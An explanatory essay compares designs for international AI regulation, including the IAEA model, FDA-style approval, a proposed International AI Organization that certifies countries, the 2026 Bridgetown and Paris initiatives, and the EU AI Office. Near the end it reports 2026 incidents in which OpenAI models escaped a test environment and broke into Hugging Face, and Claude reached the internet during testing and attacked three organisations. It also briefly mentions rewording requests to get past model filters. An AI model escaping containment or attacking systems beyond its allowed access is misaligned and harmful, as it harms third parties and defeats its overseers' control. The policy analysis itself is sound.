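The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. If they find a violation, the agency can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. On paper, this is the strongest enforcement available to any of the four bodies.

International inspectors detected a problem with North Korea's nuclear program early, but the great powers could not agree on what to do about it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused to let them examine two more sites, and in April 1993 the agency referred it to the Security Council. China, which has a veto, opposed sanctions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after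 that test, more than 13 years after the referral. North Korea had carried out six tests by the end of 2017.

Referral to the UN Security Council can achieve more when its permanent members agree. After the IAEA reported Iran to the Council in 2006, years of sanctions helped produce a 2015 deal under which Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment again.

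The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI body that followed the same pattern would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. Trager and colleagues also consider the Security Council too political and too slow for AI.

### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues base their design on how aviation, shipping and banking are regulated internationally. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify a country's system for regulating AI rather than individual companies or models, an approach they call jurisdictional certification.

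A group of states would first found the organisation, perhaps "beginning with just a few major players", as Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. It could be a UN agency, a partnership between governments and private organisations, or an independent nonprofit like ICANN. Its certificates would take effect through the members' own trade laws, so the founders would not have to grant it powers by treaty. The IAIO might therefore not be an intergovernmental body, though it would depend on governments as much as one would.

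The organisation would next write minimum standards together with national regulators. One option is to require each country to issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | The company describes its data, hardware and training plans in advance, and it or an outside evaluator assesses the risks |
| AI company | Trains models above a set amount of computing | The company shows that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before |
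| Data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | The operator accounts for its chips, reports customers who train frontier models and turns away unlicensed ones |

The model threshold is low enough to have covered DeepSeek's V3, which fell below both the American and European thresholds. A national regulator would issue the licences, control access to released models and punish violations. A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still impose any penalties.

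The IAIO would then audit the country to check that the standards were in national law and that the regulator could enforce them. FATF offers a model for this, because it grades countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on the text of their laws. A country that passed would receive a certificate.

Members would make the certificate valuable by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, if a carmaker built its driving software on a model from an uncertified country, members could refuse the cars as well as the model. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

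Each government would be tempted to let the others enforce trade restrictions while its own companies kept trading with uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. This makes enforcement the default but also makes the system brittle. If a very large market left, other members might have to choose between trading with it and keeping their certificates, and several could leave too.

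Some evidence supports linking the rules to trade. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of international treaties and found that most had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. But trade penalties may not work for a treaty on AI safety, since governments may obey trade treaties mainly because they profit from trade.

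Certifying countries rather than companies also helps protect secrets. Inspectors who examined a leading laboratory closely enough to judge its safety could learn how to build its models, and some governments would want their nationals on the team for that reason. Under this design, only the home country's regulator would need to inspect the company. The IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards. For example, it could not set a sensible computing threshold without knowing how efficient the latest training methods are.

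Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. But the convention took more than two further years to come into force, and those governments were not trying to restrain an industry that two rivals dominated.

### One release under three designs

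Suppose a company in country A plans to offer a new model worldwide on 1 March. In January, its tests suggest the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The company believes its filters will block requests for such help. Several leading developers are based in country A, and its government wants them to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

A regulator modelled on ISO could not stop the release on 1 March. The company would decide for itself how much risk to accept, and at worst it would later lose its certificate and some cautious customers.

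An international regulator modeled on the FDA would require an AI company to submit evidence that its model is safe and wait for approval. The regulator's scientists might find that rewording a request gets past the model's filters, and refuse approval. If the company's home country had written the regulator's decisions into its own law, its courts could enforce the refusal, which would keep the model out of every country. But the home country might side with the company, and could also leave the treaty. The regulator could then only ask its other members to block the service in their territory. Those members could order app stores, payment companies and cloud providers to drop the model, though determined users would still reach it.

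Under the IAIO, country A's regulator would decide whether to allow the release. It would have known about the model since before training, and could demand better filters, limit access to vetted customers or refuse the release. The IAIO would take no part and might never see the model. If the regulator approved the release to help the company, the model would come out on 1 March. The IAIO might discover the problem at its next audit, withdraw country A's certificate months later, and leave its members to impose their trade restrictions.

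The IAIO therefore could not stop the first bad release, but it might deter country A from being so lenient. Suppose leniency earns country A's developers an extra 10 a year, and they earn 70 a year from customers in member countries. If they would lose those customers for a year along with the certificate, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the certificate is more than about 14% (10/70). If sales to members were only 15 a year, the chance would have to be more than about 67%. The members would also lose access to country A's models, which might be the best available, so they would hesitate to carry out the threat.

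If country A's government is willing to act, both the FDA-style regulator and the IAIO can prevent the release. The FDA-style regulator would hold every company to the same judgement, while the IAIO would require governments to share fewer secrets. If the government is unwilling, other countries would have to rely on much the same tool under either design, restricting access to their markets.

### Consent from the United States and China

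The United States opposes the idea behind all of these designs. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the country totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China is more favourable to international institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But its proposal emphasised cooperation and access to the technology, not inspections of Chinese laboratories.

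Trager and colleagues accept that this is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ, and each might use an inspection system to learn about its rivals' companies. But they share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them. To make membership more attractive, the IAIO could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

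Other countries could also begin without the two powers and hope that losing market access would eventually push them to join. That pressure worked on Mexico because American airlines could replace Mexican ones, but few countries could replace American AI. A group that barred it would harm its own companies and hospitals, much as the United States would have harmed its cancer patients by barring every unapproved supplier of cisplatin. The group could not threaten to withhold chips either, since an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones.

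A group that included the United States but not China would be much stronger. If it also included Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, it could deny China many of the inputs for frontier AI. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China, so China would probably see the IAIO as an extension of those controls and have little reason to let anyone audit its regulators.

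Bayer suggests that the United States and China start with preventing a global catastrophe, the one goal neither could easily oppose, and leave human rights and other contested values out of the agreement. Governments could veto the agreement's basic ethical standards, and AI companies would also take part. Bayer would also create a new point of control by registering the interfaces through which other software uses advanced models. A provider that broke the rules could lose its access keys. Governments would have to enforce the register, however, so it would still need the consent of both countries.

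### What certification would miss

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that states build directly for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take longer and hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for it. Similarly, ICAO's founding convention does not apply to military aircraft, and the main convention on safety at sea exempts warships.

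A military exemption would be more dangerous for AI than for aviation. An air force cannot easily pass off an airliner as a fighter, but a government could move a training run into a defence laboratory and use the finished model for almost anything. Thieves could also copy a military model as easily as a civilian one. Members could narrow the exemption by requiring a licence before anyone used a military model outside the armed forces, though they would have to trust each other to declare such transfers.

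A country might also hide a training run from the auditors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had concealed nuclear sites from its inspectors and began to consider intelligence from member states. It limited who could see the material and punished leaks so that states would keep sharing. The IAIO could do the same, and could keep a register of who owns advanced chips. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and discrepancies in the chip count would give auditors a reason to investigate.

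However, the suggested licences leave room for evasion. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many companies used in 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, or 10²⁴ in about 29 days. A company could therefore use a data centre just under the 1,000-chip limit to train a model above the computing threshold in a month. The company would need a licence for the model, but the data centre's operator would not have to report the training run. Trager and colleagues note that regulators could measure a data centre's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and watch for companies that split a run between several sites.

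Bayer warns that restrictions may drive development underground, as Prohibition did to drinking in the United States in the 1920s, and would then provide neither control nor transparency. This is a better argument against banning small models than against licensing large ones, because a frontier training run is much harder to hide than a distillery. It needs equipment that very few companies make and a great deal of power.

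Open-weight models are the hardest case for trade restrictions because people can download them for free without going through an importer or customs. Members could still forbid their companies to build products on an uncertified model, and could require certified countries to control open releases by their own developers. Timber certifiers face a similar problem, since wood looks the same whether or not it came from a well-managed forest. They deal with it by tracking the wood from one certified company to the next. Regulators could ask companies to keep similar records for AI models, but fine-tuning can disguise a model's origin, and a criminal who has downloaded the model won't keep records. The rules could make an uncertified open-weight model less profitable, but they couldn't reduce the danger from copies already in circulation.

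### Trade rules and influence

Import bans could break the WTO agreements, which generally forbid members to discriminate between foreign suppliers. Trager and colleagues believe that a well-designed ban would be lawful, because the agreements make exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. To judge whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels consider four things:

- how important its aim is;
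- how much it contributes to that aim;
- how far it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

WTO rules would probably allow a ban on a model that helps people make pathogens. A ban on cars whose designers used a chatbot from an uncertified country would be much harder to defend, since it would restrict a great deal of trade and do little for safety. The security exception may not justify that ban either, because a WTO panel held in 2019 that governments do not have the sole say on whether the exception applies.

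The members would be in a stronger position if the WTO treated the IAIO's rules as international standards. The WTO might not do so if the IAIO restricted who could join. In 2012 its Appellate Body refused to treat a definition of dolphin-safe tuna as an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. The IAIO could start small, but it should let any country apply.

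Countries without leading AI companies object instead that others would write the rules for them. FATF has about 40 members, but its lists affect some 200 countries and territories. The lists can also become political. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that the Indian government had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and spare most of the poorest, which suggests it took at least some of the criticism seriously.

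Reserving board seats for advanced countries would give other countries even less say in the rules, but without those seats the advanced countries might not join. Trager and colleagues propose balancing the board with members from other countries and civil society, and offering practical help with compliance. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the aviation regulator's staff. Such help makes it easier for poor countries to comply with the rules but gives them no more say in setting them.

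### The calls from Bridgetown and Paris

Small countries had a more prominent part in the UN's latest initiative. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks and wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His proposals listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, but not licences, trade restrictions or a power to stop a release. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the talks will need another advocate.

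Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale. A government could put such a clause in its own contracts without waiting for a treaty, but a country as small as Barbados would have more bargaining power if others demanded the same terms.

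France had gathered a group of governments and companies two weeks earlier. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) dates from 9 November. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On open-weight models, they only acknowledge the danger that people will remove safeguards.

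The list of signatories has changed since the meeting. The Dutch government named nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration, which sets no shared limits on risk, is too weak.

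In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. The IAIO would also make market access conditional, but on countries' laws rather than companies' promises. Without common limits, a company could sign the principles and still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

The American position makes a binding agreement unlikely for now. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, between the two meetings, President Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The bills in Congress that would let the US government block dangerous models could eventually create a domestic system that could be aligned with those of other countries. Until then, an IAIO that certified countries by their laws would probably have to deny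 certification to the United States.

### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU already has a regulator that can order an AI model off the market in 27 countries. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission says it can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than nine billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

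The Commission normally starts with talks. If a developer offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Companies that have signed the code of practice can expect fewer demands for information than those that have not, such as Meta.

These powers resemble the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, but the office has few staff to use them. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

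Two incidents in the summer of 2026 may become the first big test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January, but the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

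An order against either company could have political consequences beyond the case. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The US government can use access to the American market to counter the leverage that Europe's market gives the Commission over American developers.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the act applies, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission can recall a model from European customers but cannot penalise a developer whose model escapes before anyone has bought it.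 The founders of an international body could avoid this dispute by including testing and internal use in its mandate from the start.
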